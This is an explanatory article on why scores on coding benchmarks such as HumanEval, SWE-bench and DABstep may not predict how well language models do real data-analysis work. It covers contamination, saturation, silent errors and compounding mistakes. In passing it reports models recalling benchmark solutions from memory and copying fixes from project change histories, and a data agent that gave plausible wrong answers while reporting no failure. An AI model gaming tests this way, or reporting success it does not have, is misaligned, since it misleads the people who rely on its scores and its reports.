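# Why code-generation scores on standard programming tests may not predict performance on real data-analysis work

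## What do standard programming tests measure?

A code-generation benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks for testing large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers give every model the same tasks, run the code it writes and count how often the code works. The best-known benchmarks date from 2021, and for several years people usually judged how well a model could program by its scores on them.

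Data analysts write code, such as queries and short scripts to find out why sales fell in March. How well a near-perfect score on a programming test predicts skill at this work depends a good deal on what the test contains, and the oldest tests are quite narrow.

### One short function with a complete description

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced HumanEval to test Codex, an OpenAI model related to the one that powered the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. HumanEval is a function-level programming test with 164 Python problems, each of which requires one short function. Unit tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, check the answer automatically by calling the function with known inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. Chen and colleagues wrote all the problems by hand because they had trained Codex on a large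 share of the public code on GitHub, which already held solutions to many published exercises.

The documentation of EvalScope, a toolkit for testing models, reproduces the first problem. Here it is with the description paraphrased and two of the tests lightly rewritten:

```python
def has_close_elements(numbers: List[float], threshold: float) -> bool:
    # Are any two numbers in the list closer together than the threshold?
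```

# Two of the tests
numbers = [1.0, 2.0, 3.9, 4.0, 5.0, 2.2]
has_close_elements(numbers, 0.3)     # must return True
has_close_elements(numbers, 0.05)    # must return False
```

The top line is the function's signature, which gives its name, inputs and output type. The model is given the signature, the description and a couple of worked examples, and writes the rest. Since 3.9 and 4.0 are 0.1 apart, the right answer is True for a threshold of 0.3 and False for 0.05. An incorrect function that compared each number only with its neighbour in the list would pass both checks, so a problem needs many tests before a pass is good evidence that the code is correct.

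The other standard test of this kind is MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), which Austin, Odena and colleagues built at Google and presented in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021). Crowdworkers with basic knowledge of Python wrote its 974 tasks. A task description is usually one sentence long and comes with three tests, and the reference solutions average 6.8 lines. Austin and colleagues told the workers to make the descriptions concrete enough that a person could write the code without asking for clarification.

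Some descriptions fell short of that (one task was to count the squares in a rectangle), so the researchers checked and edited a subset of 426 by hand, fixing vague wording, odd function signatures and tests that did not match the text. On 100 problems that exist in both versions, the model's success rate rose from 63% to 79% after the editing. A high score on HumanEval or MBPP means that the model usually writes correct code when given a short, self-contained and unambiguous request with one right behaviour.

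### How pass@k works

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same problem put to it ten times can produce ten different programs, some right and some wrong. The usual measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Drawing exactly k answers and looking would give a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c answers that pass all the tests, and compute for each problem

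$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

before averaging over problems. The fraction is the number of ways to choose k answers that are all wrong, divided by the number of ways to choose any k answers. Suppose a model writes ten programs for a problem and three of them pass, so that n = 10 and c = 3. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, the plain pass rate. For k = 5 there are 21 ways to choose five programs from the seven bad ones and 252 ways to choose five from all ten, which gives 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, comes to 0.83, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

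The jump from 0.30 to 0.92 is useful only if somebody can tell which of the five programs is correct. A version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with a single attempt at each. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when the researchers used the unit tests to choose a program, but 44.5% when they chose the program to which the model gave the highest average probability. Most of the gain came from having the unit tests as an answer key. Someone with an open question about a company's data has no such key, so pass@1 is the relevant number for them.

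### From contest problems to whole repositories

HumanEval and MBPP are public, so their problems or answers can end up in a model's training data. Researchers call this contamination, and when it happens, the score partly reflects memory. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *LiveCodeBench* by collecting new problems from programming contests and recording the date of each, so that testers can grade a model only on problems that appeared after its training data ended. Their set held 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024, with about 17 tests each.

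One model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved around 60% of the problems published on the contest site LeetCode in May 2023, but close to none of those published in September, the month DeepSeek released its models. Scores on problems from a second site, AtCoder, stayed roughly flat over the same months, so it is unlikely that contests had become harder everywhere.

Jain and colleagues also compared 2024 models' scores on LiveCodeBench's easy problems with their scores on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more thorough tests. The correlation was 0.72, and the models fell into two groups. One did about equally well on both sets of problems. The other, mostly openly downloadable models that developers had trained further for coding, did well only on HumanEval+. A small DeepSeek model scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the easy LiveCodeBench problems. It beat Google's Gemini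 Pro and an early Claude model from Anthropic on HumanEval+ but trailed both on LiveCodeBench.

Jain and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning developers had tuned these models, knowingly or not, to problems like HumanEval's. Contest problems are also harder, which could explain some of the drop. But difficulty alone would have lowered the first group's scores too, and those scores didn't drop.

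Other researchers created tests with broader tasks. BigCodeBench tests whether a model can use existing software libraries. Its 1,140 tasks involve 723 different function calls from 139 libraries, according to *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026). SWE-bench, from 2023, uses whole projects instead of single functions. Each of its 2,294 tasks is based on an issue, typically a bug report, that the maintainers of one of 12 open-source Python projects have since resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must change the code to resolve the issue. Hidden tests then check that the issue is resolved and that everything that worked before still works. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers reviewed and judged fair.

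In terminal-based tests such as Terminal-Bench, the model works as an agent. It types commands into a computer, reads the output and tries again until it marks the task as complete. A harness, the software around the model, gives it tools, runs its code and returns the results. The score therefore measures the model and the harness together.

### Where the scores stand in late 2026

HumanEval and MBPP no longer separate the best models because those models all score close to the maximum, a problem called saturation. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review from August, reports that leading models score 95% or higher on both tests and attributes most of the remaining errors to faulty test items. BigCodeBench has been slower to saturate, and according to the same review, models still score far below the human baseline of 97%.

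SWE-bench scores, like HumanEval scores before them, have risen close to the maximum. The best score at the test's launch in October 2023 was 1.96%, and in June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 95.0% on the Verified subset. By then OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as hidden tests that require a function name the task never mentions. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could also reproduce details of some tasks or their official solutions from memory.

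Together, the two findings cast doubt on the later record. About 82 tasks are flawed, and a score of 95% on 500 tasks allows only 25 failures. Claude Fable 5 must therefore have passed at least 57 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass honestly. Some of those passes may be good guesses, but memory is the more likely explanation for many. For example, while solving one such task, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter from a project's release notes. The tests required that parameter, but the task description did not.

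OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The best score on its public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after catching models copying solutions from the projects' change histories.

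Saturation can hide large differences between models, most plainly on Terminal-Bench. *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review from October 2026, collects developers' own figures for version 2.1, on which five models from five companies score between 88.2% and 90.6%. Claude Opus 5 (89.1%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (88.8%) are only 0.3 points apart. On version 4.0 they are 15.3 points apart, at 52.6% and 37.3%, in results that OpenAI published when it launched a newer model, *GPT-6 Astra*.

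That launch page, from September 2026, is also a fair guide to which coding tests a leading laboratory still considers worth reporting. Its coding results cover Terminal-Bench 4.0, two newer software-engineering tests called DeepSWE and FrontierCode, a set of private database tasks and a combined index from Artificial Analysis, but not HumanEval, MBPP, LiveCodeBench or SWE-bench. Leading models' scores on the newer measures are also converging. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) listed four leading models at 59, 58, 58 and 55 points on its coding-agent index.

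### Two meanings of "predict"

The claim that a programming score predicts performance on other work can be about level or rank. If it is about level, it means that a model with a high score on one test will also have a high score on the other. If it is about rank, it means that the model that leads on one test will also lead on the other, whatever the scores are. A manager deciding whether to give a job to a model at all needs a prediction of level, but a prediction of rank is enough for a buyer choosing between two models.

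Even among programming tests, one test can predict how models rank on another without predicting their scores. R&D World (2026) tabulated the scores of four Anthropic models on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. All four scored 15 to 19 points lower on Pro, but their order did not change. This is close to the most favorable case for results to carry over, because the models are closely related and so are the tests.

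A less friendly case sits in OpenAI's September results:

| Model | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.8% | 19.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | 37.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.9% | 44.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | 55.8% |

Spearman's rank correlation is the usual measure of how well two rankings agree. It runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order), and for these six models it is 0.03. Six models are very few, and the top four on DeepSWE are within 1.4 points of one another, so rerunning the test could change their order. But chance differences of that size can't explain the results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is second on one test and last by 18 points on the other.

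A model's score on a standard test can be a poor guide to how high it will score on other code, even code of similar length. Kumarappan and colleagues built their benchmark, DevBench, from patterns in over a billion uses of code-completion tools. Each task asks the model to fill a gap in a program. The gaps average about 12 lines, roughly the size of a whole HumanEval problem. The nine models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the best model filled 43.5% of the gaps correctly.

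One task asks the model to write the step that resumes a paused subscription in an existing program. The model must work out from the surrounding code that a waiting period applies and that an existing routine keeps the log consistent. A one-sentence description of this task would leave out much of what the model needs, whereas HumanEval's short descriptions contain nearly all of it. Two reviewers checked each item, but the hidden checks may still have failed some acceptable answers, as happened with SWE-bench.

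HumanEval scores of 95% and above are therefore weak evidence of how well models do harder work. Models with such scores get anywhere from 19% to 58% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and the HumanEval scores are too close together to rank the leading models for data analysis or anything else.

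## How does an analyst's task differ from writing a function that passes tests?

Suppose the manager of an online shop asks for the average order value in March. Somebody exports the orders to a file with six rows. The file contains only the first two columns below. An analyst would have to find the information in the third column by asking colleagues or searching other tables.

| Order | Amount | What lies behind the row |
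|---|---|---|
| A1 | 100 | an ordinary order |
| A2 | 50 | an ordinary order |
| A2 | 50 | a duplicate of the row above |
| A3 | -100 | the refund of A1 |
| T9 | 30 | a purchase by a test account |
| A4 | 20,00 | an ordinary order of 20, with a decimal comma |

The quickest program converts the amounts to numbers and takes their mean. In pandas, a widely used Python library for working with tables, that takes two lines:

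```python
amounts = pd.to_numeric(orders["amount"], errors="coerce")
amounts.mean()    # 26.0
```

The setting `errors="coerce"` turns anything that pandas cannot read as a number into a blank, and `mean` skips blanks. The program therefore drops A4 without a warning and averages the other five rows, which gives (100 + 50 + 50 − 100 + 30) / 5 = 26. No sensible definition of average order value gives 26, because the calculation counts one order twice, treats a refund as an order, includes a fake customer and leaves out a real one.

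A more careful analyst removes the duplicate and the test purchase and repairs A4, but must still decide whether to count A1, which the shop later refunded. If refunded orders don't count, the average is (50 + 20) / 2 = 35. If the company counts every customer order at its original value, the average is (100 + 50 + 20) / 3 = 56.67. Either could be right, depending on the company's definition. All three programs run, and nobody can tell from the file which average the manager wants.

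Here is the same arithmetic as a function-level item:

```python
def average_order_value(values: List[float]) -> float:
    # Return the mean of the order values, rounded to two decimals.

average_order_value([100.0, 50.0, 20.0])    # must return 56.67
```

A model that scores 95% on HumanEval will almost certainly get this item right, because whoever wrote it has already made every decision that determines whether the answer is 56.67, 35 or 26.

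### What the author of a test item has already settled

The test item's author has already found and repaired the data. An analyst has to work out which table holds the orders, whether it covers the whole of March and what each odd row means. Writing code is often a small part of cleaning data. The second A2 row may be an export fault, or it may be the second item in a two-item order, in which case deleting it would be a mistake and the average of the original order values would be 73.33.

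Chapman, Clinton and colleagues (2000) note in *CRISP-DM 1.0*, a manual for data-mining projects, that such repairs generally depend on knowledge of the business as well as of the data. Sometimes the analyst has to add rows. The manual's example is customers who bought nothing all year and so have no record in the raw data. Omitting them makes average spending per customer come out too high.

The author has also turned a question into a specification. MBPP's writers were told to describe each problem clearly enough to code from, but managers get no such instructions when they ask for an analysis. Chapman and colleagues observe that clients often have competing aims, and that an analyst who doesn't sort these out at the start may put great effort into producing "the right answers to the wrong questions". The shop's manager may want to know whether a discount made people buy more per order,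 or whether orders bring in enough to cover delivery. Refunds matter much more to the second question.

Even a clear aim may not settle how to define "average order value", because the company may already have a definition that all its reports follow. A domain convention is a definition or rule like this, which a field or company uses but an analyst cannot learn from the data alone. Chapman and colleagues recommend compiling a glossary of business terms at the start, and "average order value" would belong in it.

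A function is finished once it does what its description requires, but it is harder to know when an analysis is finished. In *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey data agents, which are language models that run code and queries in a loop to answer questions about data. They point out that an agent cannot plan the whole sequence in advance because the best next step depends on results it doesn't have yet. An analyst who notices the −100 looks for refunds and may find that some of March's refunds belong to February's orders, which raises the question of which month to count them in. Chapman and colleagues accept that the criterion of success may be as loose as "give useful insights into the relationships", and advise naming the person who will judge whether it has been met.

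Finally, the manager's question doesn't come with tests, as the item does. An analyst can compare the figure with February's or reconcile the total with the accounts, but these checks can only suggest that something is wrong. If the program had taken the comma in "20,00" for a thousands separator and read 2,000, the mean of the six rows would have been 355, and anyone would have checked it again. But an average of 26 looks plausible in a shop whose orders run from 20 to 100.

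A test item can involve data-analysis code and still supply all of this. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) describes DS-Bench, a set of 1,000 problems on Python's data-science libraries. Each problem comes with a function signature, input and output formats, worked examples and a large set of test cases. A high score is good evidence that a model knows the libraries, which an analyst needs to know too, but the problems are specified in the same way as the function above.

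### Silent errors

The program that returned 26 made a silent error, meaning that the code ran without crashing but gave a wrong answer. A loud error crashes the run, so the agent can see that something is wrong and try again. For *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, a 2026 paper from the neighbouring field of computer simulation of materials, experts classified the errors that language-model agents made. In a task on the movement of lithium ions, all five runs of the basic set-up contained silent errors and would have returned plausible but incorrect results. In a task on depositing copper, runs with strong models had two loud errors and no silent ones.

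In data analysis, silent errors seem to be the more common kind. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran a data agent called DS-STAR on 1,054 tasks from three data-analysis benchmarks and audited the 580 runs that scored zero. In 405 of them (70%), the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong answer and reported no failure, even though it has a built-in routine for checking its work. Silent errors made up 42% of all the answers it delivered.

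One task required two top-five rankings side by side. The agent merged the two tables without specifying how to match their rows, so the software paired every row of one with every row of the other. This produced a tidy 25-row table in which most rows were meaningless.

Yan and colleagues then built RADAR, a harness that checks many operations automatically. It rejects a merge like that one until the agent supplies a pairing rule. It also rejects a filter for "United States" if a complete list of the column's values contains only "USA" and "Canada". With the same underlying model, silent errors fell from 405 to 289.

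RADAR reduced some kinds of error much more than others. Mistakes in transforming the data fell from 12.4% of delivered answers to 3.7%, while mistakes in choosing the data or the scope of the question, already the most frequent kind, fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. The difference makes sense because software can check whether a merge has a pairing rule without any information about the business, but it can identify T9 as a test account only if somebody has recorded that. All the systems in the main comparison ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A stronger model might well make fewer errors of both kinds, but it would still need that record to identify the account.

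Visible errors can be misleading too. Zhou and colleagues note that a crash is often only a late symptom of an earlier mistake and gives little evidence about which step caused it.

### How errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets t steps in a row right with probability p^t. At 95% per step, ten steps succeed 0.95¹⁰ of the time, or about 60%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the number of steps at which the success rate drops to some level s:

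$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If s is one half and the result is rounded up, a model with 95% accuracy per step reaches that point after 14 steps, and a model with 99% accuracy reaches it after 69. A gain of four percentage points on a short test may therefore let a model handle a job about five times as long. Small gains near the top of a scale are worth taking seriously for this reason, although a saturated test can't measure them reliably.

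The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, the steps are independent and the model never corrects itself. Real agents do catch some of their mistakes. If an agent fixes half of its mistakes before moving on, its effective accuracy rises to 97.5% per step, and its chance of completing ten steps correctly rises from 60% to 78%. Error messages make mistakes much easier to fix, so the benefit is probably smaller where most errors produce no message.

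Dependence between steps can also do harm, because a mistake in one step can make later ones wrong. If an analyst takes T9 for a customer in the first step, the customer count, the average and the monthly trend all come out wrong, however good the later code is. With ten steps at 95% again, the tenth result, which is usually the one the manager sees, would be right 95% of the time if each mistake affected only its own step. If each step builds on the one before and nobody corrects anything, the tenth result is right only when all ten steps are, which is 60% of the time.

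Language models can also become less accurate because of their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total as new words arrived. The models had the data, the plan and the rule, and all but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, kept the total correct for 15 turns in fewer than half of its runs.

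The researchers then edited the record of the model's earlier answers. The more errors they put in, the worse the model did at turn 100. With a fully correct record it did much better, though still not as well as at the start. Past errors did not have this effect on models that reason before they answer. One of these models, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports a related weakness in Qwen3 models. Inserting extra blocks of text impaired the models' ability to keep a counter far more than their handling of the current item. A long analysis also requires this kind of bookkeeping, such as remembering which filter is in force.

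However, a model that reasons can still work from a wrong premise. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turned public data-analysis notebooks into sessions of about 33 linked requests and tested five models that reasoned as they worked. Depending on the model, 52% to 69% of failures came from losing track of the session. The most common of these failures was doing the current step correctly but starting from a wrong earlier result.

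Accuracy dropped by nearly 47 percentage points between the first tenth of a session and the last. Inherited errors can't explain the whole drop, because some kinds of later request, such as going back to an earlier version of the analysis, are harder in themselves. The models also took fewer steps per request as a session went on, which gave them fewer chances to detect errors.

Xu and colleagues wiped the code environment partway through, so the model had to rebuild its tables from the conversation. Sessions that had gone badly without the wipe went slightly better with it, and sessions that had gone well went much worse. They interpret this as a trade-off between clearing out old errors and losing good work. That is plausible, but some of the pattern would appear even if wiping did nothing, because they grouped the sessions by their scores on the same turns they then compared. Unusually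 good or bad results tend to be more ordinary the second time.

### What analysts do, and how much of it is code

Finding the average order value answers one small question. The standard description of a whole project is CRISP-DM, the CRoss-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining. A group of companies including DaimlerChrysler and the software firm SPSS developed it in the late 1990s. It has six phases, which Chapman and colleagues divide into 24 tasks.

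*CRISP-DM Twenty Years Later* (Martínez-Plumed, Contreras-Ochando et al., 2019) kept the six phases and added ten activities. Six are exploratory, for projects that start without anyone knowing what the data might be useful for, and four are for managing data. The last column of this table is a rough judgement, based on the definitions, of how much of each activity consists of writing code, and is not part of either scheme.

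| Activity | What it involves | Code |
|---|---|---|
| **CRISP-DM phases** | | |
| Business understanding | finding out what the client wants and turning it into a data problem | little |
| Data understanding | collecting and exploring data, checking their quality | central |
| Data preparation | selecting, cleaning, combining and reformatting data | central |
| Modelling | choosing, fitting and tuning models | central |
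| Evaluation | checking the results against the business aim | little |
| Deployment | delivering a report or a working system | some |
| **Exploratory** | | |
| Goal exploration | finding business goals that data could serve | little |
| Data source exploration | discovering new and valuable sources | some |
| Data value exploration | finding out what value the data might hold | some |
| Result exploration | relating results to business goals | little |
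| Narrative exploration | drawing stories out of the data, in text or charts | some |
| Product exploration | finding ways to turn the value into a service or app | little |
| **Data management** | | |
| Data acquisition | obtaining or creating data, for example with sensors | some |
| Data simulation | simulating a system to produce data | central |
| Data architecting | designing how to store and integrate data | central |
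| Data release | opening data to others through databases or interfaces | central |

By this count, code is central to six of the 16 activities, and even those involve decisions that aren't about code. Data preparation, for example, begins with choosing which data to include, and Chapman and colleagues expect the analyst to write down the reasons.

The activities have no fixed order. Chapman and colleagues say that moving back and forth between phases is always necessary, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues describe each project as its own path through the 16 activities. In their reconstruction of one project, the Spanish bank BBVA looked through its card-payment data for something of value and settled on an interactive website about tourists' spending. It then prepared the data, studied the resulting charts to decide which companies to offer a tailored version, and collected stories to attract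 an audience. The project involved no modelling, and data preparation was the only one of its five activities in which code is central.

In 2019 Martínez-Plumed and colleagues thought software had largely automated modelling, but not data preparation or deployment, and expected exploratory work to be harder still to automate. Models can now do much more. In *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects*, Hughes and Alexander (2026) had seven models carry out whole projects, from downloading a dataset to writing a short paper, using open data from the City of Toronto. An automated grader marked the results with a rubric for university students, and the best models did about as well as a good undergraduate.

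The marks were uneven, however. Claude Opus 4.6, the top scorer, averaged 2.93 points out of 3 for the code that checks the dataset for problems, but 2.80 out of 4 for the abstract. Many models also did poorly at explaining how something in the world becomes an entry in the dataset, which an analyst must understand to recognize T9 as a test account. Hughes and Alexander graded only five projects per model, so small differences in score mean little.

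Testini and colleagues classified 34 evaluations of language models in data science by the same 16 activities, and found that most concentrate on data understanding, data preparation and modelling, the three CRISP-DM phases in which code is central. Only four of the 34 require any business understanding, and none of them grades it directly.

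## How far do scores fall as tasks come closer to real analysis?

Language models have generally scored lower on data benchmarks that require them to do more of the analyst's work. The table lists six data benchmarks, starting with the one most like HumanEval, and gives a score for each from around the time it appeared.

| Benchmark | Typical task | Tasks | Early score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 (2022) | write a few lines of code to answer a programmer's question | 1,000 | 43% |
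| DSCodeBench (2025) | write a longer function using data-science libraries | 1,000 | 39% |
| DA-Code (2024) | explore, clean or model supplied data files | 500 | 31% |
| DSBench (2024) | answer questions from financial-modelling competitions | 466 | 34% |
| KramaBench (2025) | find the right files in a large collection and compute an answer | 104 | 45% |
| DABstep, hard tasks (2025) | apply a payments company's fee rules to its transactions | 378 | 15% |

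The scores don't fall steadily, partly because they come from different models and harnesses. A 2022 version of Codex scored 43% on DS-1000, GPT-4o scored 39% on DSCodeBench, and DS-STAR, Google's purpose-built data agent, scored 45% on KramaBench. Gaps of a few points between rows therefore don't show that one benchmark is harder than another, but the scores on DABstep's hard tasks differ from the rest by much more than that.

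### From snippets to folders of files

DS-1000 takes its problems from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and its solutions average fewer than four lines. DSCodeBench, which Testini and colleagues describe under its earlier name, DS-Bench, draws on code from GitHub. Its solutions average 22.5 lines, and it has about 200 tests per problem, far more than HumanEval. Both benchmarks still specify exactly what the code must do.

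DA-Code and DSBench supply data files that the model must inspect before it can write useful code. DSBench's 466 analysis questions come from ModelOff, a competition for people who build financial models in Excel. Another 74 DSBench tasks, from the competition site Kaggle, require building a predictive model. KramaBench's 104 questions draw on about 1,700 files, and the agent must also work out which ones it needs.

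Open-ended work is even harder. *DAComp* (Lei et al., 2026) tested agents on building data pipelines and on analysis tasks with no single fixed answer. Agents succeeded on fewer than 20% of the pipeline tasks and scored below 40% on average on the analysis tasks.

A low score can also mean that the test is faulty, as with SWE-bench. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected tasks from 54 benchmarks for *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, kept the ones that leading models usually failed, and had people inspect the most promising candidates. The reviewers rejected roughly a third of these as broken. It therefore helps to know what DABstep asks and whether its answers are right before interpreting the 15% score.

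### What DABstep contains

The payments company Adyen and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, built the DABstep benchmark. Its 450 questions come from queries that Adyen's analysts had handled (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025, *DABstep*), but its data are artificial. According to the launch post, *Data Agent Benchmark for Multi-step Reasoning* (Egg, Iglesias and colleagues, 2025), Adyen generated the merchants, fees and transaction values and deliberately raised the fraud rates.

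The agent gets seven files. The largest is a table of about 138,000 card payments, and another holds 1,000 fee rules. Three small tables describe the merchants, their lines of business and the banks that process their payments. The other two are a guide to the payments table and a manual of about 22,000 characters that explains how fees work.

One of the 72 easy tasks is to find the card scheme with the highest average fraud rate in 2023. (A card scheme is a network like Visa, though the ones here are invented.) The 378 hard tasks mostly concern fees, and an agent cannot solve them without the manual.

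A fee rule has up to nine conditions and a price. Rule 1 covers non-credit payments on the TransactPlus scheme, with authorization code B or C, at merchants in any of eight listed categories. Its other five conditions are blank. The fee is €0.10 plus 0.19% of the amount, or €0.29 on a €100 payment.

Under the manual's rules, a blank condition means that any value will do. An ordinary database filter treats a blank as a failure to match. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, the two readings of the credit condition look like this, with `f` for the fee rule and `p` for the payment:

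```sql
-- Drops every rule that leaves the credit condition blank
f.is_credit = p.is_credit

-- Keeps those rules
(f.is_credit IS NULL OR f.is_credit = p.is_credit)
```

Both versions run, but the first returns too few rules and therefore a wrong fee. Ye (2026), in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, considers silent errors like this the main source of DABstep's difficulty, and notes that the hard tasks don't require unusual SQL.

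Every task has one correct answer, which is a number, a short text or a list. The scoring program ignores differences in formatting and allows for small rounding errors and near-identical spelling. In a check by Egg and colleagues, its marks matched those of human judges on all 75 answers. There is no partial credit, so a list with one wrong entry scores zero.

The test's 378 hard tasks come from only 23 core questions. Egg and colleagues made about 16 versions of each question by changing details such as the merchant or the month. This guards against lucky guesses, but it also means an agent can gain or lose dozens of tasks depending on whether it understands a single rule.

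### One hard question, step by step

One hard task asks for the ID numbers of all the fee rules that applied to a merchant called Belles_cookbook_store on 10 January 2023. An analyst could solve it like this:

1. Read the manual to learn how rules match payments.
2. Look up the merchant. It has account type R, category code 5942 and a capture delay (the time before it collects the money) of one day.
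3. Select its payments for that date. There are 37, in 17 combinations of card scheme, credit status and authorization code.
4. Calculate its total payments and fraud rate for the whole of January, because some rules apply only to merchants within a certain range.
5. For each payment, keep every rule whose nine conditions are all either blank or met.
6. List the ID numbers of those rules, each one once.

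Egg and colleagues print the full record of an attempt by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models in their comparison. The agent read the manual first. Its code then crashed because it assumed the wrong format for the merchant file, but the error message showed the problem and the next try worked. The agent then found the 37 payments and wrote code to match them against the rules. This table compares the nine conditions with what that code checks.

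| Condition | Where to find the merchant's value | Checked? |
|---|---|---|
| Card scheme | each payment | yes |
| Credit or not | each payment | yes |
| Authorization code | each payment | yes |
| Account type | merchant file | yes |
| Merchant category | merchant file | yes |
| Capture delay | merchant file, then convert days to a range in the manual | no |
| Domestic payment or not | compare the countries of the two banks | no |
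| Monthly fraud rate | calculate from all January payments | no |
| Monthly volume | calculate from all January payments | no |

The agent checked the five conditions that need only a direct comparison and skipped the four that need a conversion or a calculation first. It returned 32 rules, which included all the correct ones along with others that didn't apply, so it scored zero.

Egg and colleagues blame the missing monthly figures for the wrong answer, although the agent had read about them in the manual a few steps earlier. They found that elsewhere, too, agents usually applied a formula that the manual spelled out but were much more likely to miss a rule whose consequences they had to work out themselves. The other two omissions might have been enough to make this answer wrong anyway.

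Other hard tasks require much more code. In one, the analyst must work out how much a merchant's fees for 2023 would have changed if the merchant had belonged to a different category. This means matching rules to a whole year of payments, calculating the fees, then changing the category and repeating both steps. The human-written solution is 220 lines long, about ten times the average in DSCodeBench.

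### The first results

In June 2025 Egg and colleagues reported results for 16 models. Each model could run Python code in a simple harness, usually for at most ten steps. Selected results follow.

| Model | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76.39% | 14.55% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.00% | 13.76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.67% | 12.70% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.56% | 12.43% |
| GPT-4o | 66.67% | 6.08% |
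| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 77.78% | 5.03% |

The best model solved 55 of the 378 hard tasks. Scores on the easy tasks predicted scores on the hard ones poorly, even though both sets use the same files, harness and scoring. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored slightly higher than o4-mini on the easy tasks but only about a third as high on the hard ones. The rank correlation between easy and hard scores is 0.51 across all 16 models, and 0.27 without the two models that came last on both sets.

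The launch post gives a human score only for the easy tasks, which was 62% after more than three hours of work. Most of the models beat that. Without a human score for the hard tasks, the 14.55% score shows that the models did badly on them, but not how far behind people they were.

Faulty official answers can't be the main explanation for the low scores. Ye translated the manual's rules into two database views (stored queries) that compute fees automatically. The views gave the official answer on all 176 hard tasks they covered, more than half of the 332 in Ye's set, so at least those answers follow from the documents the agents had.

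### How later systems raised the score

DS-STAR scored about 45% on the hard tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 12.70% for the same model in the simple harness. DS-STAR ranked first on the public leaderboard on 18 September 2025, according to sysdesign-wiki's *DABStep*.

Before planning, DS-STAR writes and runs a short script for each file to describe its contents. It then plans one step, writes and runs the code, and asks the model whether the result is enough to answer the question. If not, it adds a step or corrects an earlier one. Without the file descriptions, the score falls to about 27%, so more than half of the improvement over the simple harness depended on them.

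*Data Agents* (2026) reports a somewhat higher score, 50.79%, for DataAgent. The best systems have since scored much higher. Ye reports 89.95% and 87.57% for the top two entries that the organizers had validated. But when Adyen entered GPT-5.4, a strong model from March 2026, it scored only 22.2%. Other similarly plain entries scored between about 20% and 26%.

Most of the gap between 22% and 90% comes from preparation for this particular test. The developers of the top system wrote helper functions and checked them against DABstep's official answers. In *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026), an automatic process similarly tuned an agent on DABstep questions. It replaced a short database procedure with a large Python program for calculating fees, and set the agent to call it instead of writing its own SQL. The agent then answered 286 of 300 questions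 correctly. With such a program, the model mainly has to recognize which calculation a question requires.

Ye tried something closer to what a company could do for questions it hasn't seen yet. Using only the manual and the guide to the payments table, Ye wrote documentation that an agent could look up one rule at a time, and finalized it before the first run. The best of four models reached 77.4% on the hard tasks. One of the models was also scored against DABstep's hidden official answers. It got 51.9% when it could look up the documentation and 18.8% when the same knowledge was pasted into the prompt. Having the rule somewhere in a long text was not enough, as the Belles_cookbook_store attempt had already suggested.

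These differences are surprisingly large, given that Shi and colleagues found across their 54 benchmarks that the choice of model affected scores about five times as much as the choice of harness. This is probably because that study compared general-purpose harnesses, which give a model tools but no knowledge of the subject. DS-STAR's file descriptions and Ye's documentation give the model information about the data, and the top systems come with much of the analysis already programmed.

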